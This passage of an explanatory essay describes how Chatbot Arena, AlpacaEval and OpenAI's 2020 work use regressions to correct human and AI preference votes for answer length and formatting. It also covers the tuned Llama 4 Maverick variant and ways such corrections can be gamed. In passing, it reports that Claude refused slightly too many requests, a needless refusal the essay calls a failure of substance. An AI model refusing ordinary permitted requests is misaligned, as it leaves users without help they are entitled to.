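Correcting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, which seems at odds with the coefficients. This is partly because long answers tend to contain more formatting, so a correction for formatting alone also removes some of the effect of length. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and those for headers and bold text roughly doubled or tripled. Because of this overlap, the ranks do not show how much GPT-4o mini benefited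 from its lists in particular.

Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary on the model's surprisingly high rank, compared GPT-4o mini's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but it also benefited because Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control leaves that advantage in place because its four features do not include refusals. That seems right if a needless refusal is a failure of substance, though LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature that could be added.

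In 2026 Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception for search in August 2025. The team noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

The same regression now corrects for other biases too. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. It found that the resulting votes favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. When it began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias. Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because being on the left does not make an answer more useful.

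### The three regressions side by side

| | OpenAI, 2020 | AlpacaEval, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | trained, paid labelers | GPT-4 Turbo | the public |
| What they judge | summaries of Reddit posts | answers to 805 fixed instructions | answers to visitors' own requests |
| Features held equal | length | length | length, headers, bold text, lists |
| Measure of length difference | log of the ratio | difference in standard deviations, passed through tanh | difference divided by sum |
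| Effect of length | same for every policy | separate for each model | same for every model |
| Adjustment for the input | none | difficulty for the baseline | none |
| Main assumption about length | a given percentage always helps equally | returns diminish, and a model's own answers reveal what length is worth to it | a given relative difference helps equally in any kind of request |

OpenAI could check its judges most closely, since it had trained them and measured their agreement with the researchers. It also had the narrowest task, which makes a single value for length more plausible. The Arena applies one value to everything from arithmetic to short stories, although extra words are unlikely to matter equally in both. AlpacaEval estimates a separate value for each model, so it doesn't assume that length helps every model equally, but each estimate uses only 805 comparisons.

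Like the 2020 regression, the two newer regressions work only if a model's length advantage varies. In AlpacaEval, the tanh term is almost constant for a model whose responses are always longer than the baseline's by a similar, large margin.

Neither 2024 publication cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Dubois and colleagues took their approach from the literature on causal inference. They estimate how much the choice of model changes the vote when length stays fixed, which that literature calls a controlled direct effect. They therefore probably arrived at the method independently of OpenAI, though an indirect influence is possible because they cite Singhal and colleagues, who discuss the 2020 summarization work. LMSYS cites Dubois and colleagues and calls adding features for length and style a standard technique in statistics.

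### Equal style and actual preference

A person who asks how to fix a bicycle brake may want numbered steps, and someone learning statistics may want a long explanation. For them, length and formatting are part of what makes an answer good, so a comparison that holds style equal does not measure which chatbot they would rather use.

The Arena's coefficients can be used to calculate the size of the difference. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer by the Arena's measure. Dividing A's odds by $e^{0.249}$, or about 1.28, leaves a win rate of 54 percent. People comparing the models' actual answers would still choose A 60 percent of the time. The 54 percent estimates how often they would choose A if the answers were equally long, but nobody has seen such answers.

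LMSYS largely accepts this. Its post compares a terse model that gives correct answers with a less reliable one that writes long, nicely formatted replies, and says that the question of which is better "is not one dimensional". On this view, style control is meant to show the effects of substance and style separately, and publishing both rankings lets readers choose between them, as readers of the 2020 paper could.

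Dubois and colleagues also reply that a short instruction can make a chatbot more or less wordy, and that people who consult a benchmark usually want to know about the model itself rather than the model combined with a particular prompt. This is a good argument for developers, who write their own prompts and can ask for whatever length they need, but it is weaker for people who use a chatbot's default style.

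A harder problem, as in 2020, is that the regression may remove some of the effect of substance along with that of style. LMSYS noted that working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer longer and may also make it better. For this reason, it called its analysis observational and hoped to run randomized trials. Such a trial could separate the effects of length and substance, which reweighting existing votes cannot do, by showing voters longer and shorter versions of answers with the same content.

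### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a version of its Maverick model appeared on the Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users raised questions, the leaderboard's team said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team also said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what it expected from companies. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the version Meta had released to the public, and said it would revise its policies.

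According to the leaderboard, whose account this is, the votes were genuine. People had compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. But the score belonged to a model tuned to win such votes, and readers would naturally take it as the score of the model they could download. Style control cannot correct that mismatch, but it can estimate how much of the tuned model's advantage came from length and formatting. Outsiders can look for other causes in the published comparisons.

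Companies have strong reasons to tune for these votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were now evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on the site's scores. The site also invites companies to test unreleased models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers test variants under codenames, and public feedback can influence "which models move forward". A company that tests several variants and releases the most popular one is selecting for whatever voters like, much as best-of-N sampling selects for whatever a reward model scores highly. Correcting for four features removes only the part of the gain that came through those features.

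### Gaming the correction

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, and the uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent. But because the model's answers lost when they were short and won when they matched the baseline's length, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9 percent at equal length. Extending a steep slope too far had caused a similar error with OpenAI's news summaries.

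To limit the problem, the researchers added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This cut the score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. A simpler method averages a model's results on longer and shorter answers separately, and it was far more vulnerable, with a gain of 40.8 points. However, if a model's answers are consistently long, the penalty tends to make the regression attribute some of their advantage to the model's strength.

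Developers are unlikely to release a chatbot that stops after a few characters, but they may turn to features that the regression doesn't control for. *Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes this outcome, in which another irrelevant feature changes and quality does not improve, from overcorrection, in which quality falls without such a change. The paper's experiments concern reward models, but leaderboards also make corrections by subtracting an estimated effect.

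Something like this may have happened on the Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 follow-up, observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. It added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the style features. The timing fits a shift from formatting to tone, but developers could have made their models more expressive for other reasons. LMArena also cautioned that a positive tone might accompany better answers, in which case subtracting its effect would overcorrect.

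The Arena estimates its style coefficients from the same votes as the models' strengths, so its correction, unlike a fixed correction to a reward model, can change as new models and votes arrive. This keeps the correction current only for features already in the regression. If models develop a new habit that voters like, it will count as strength until someone adds it to the regression.
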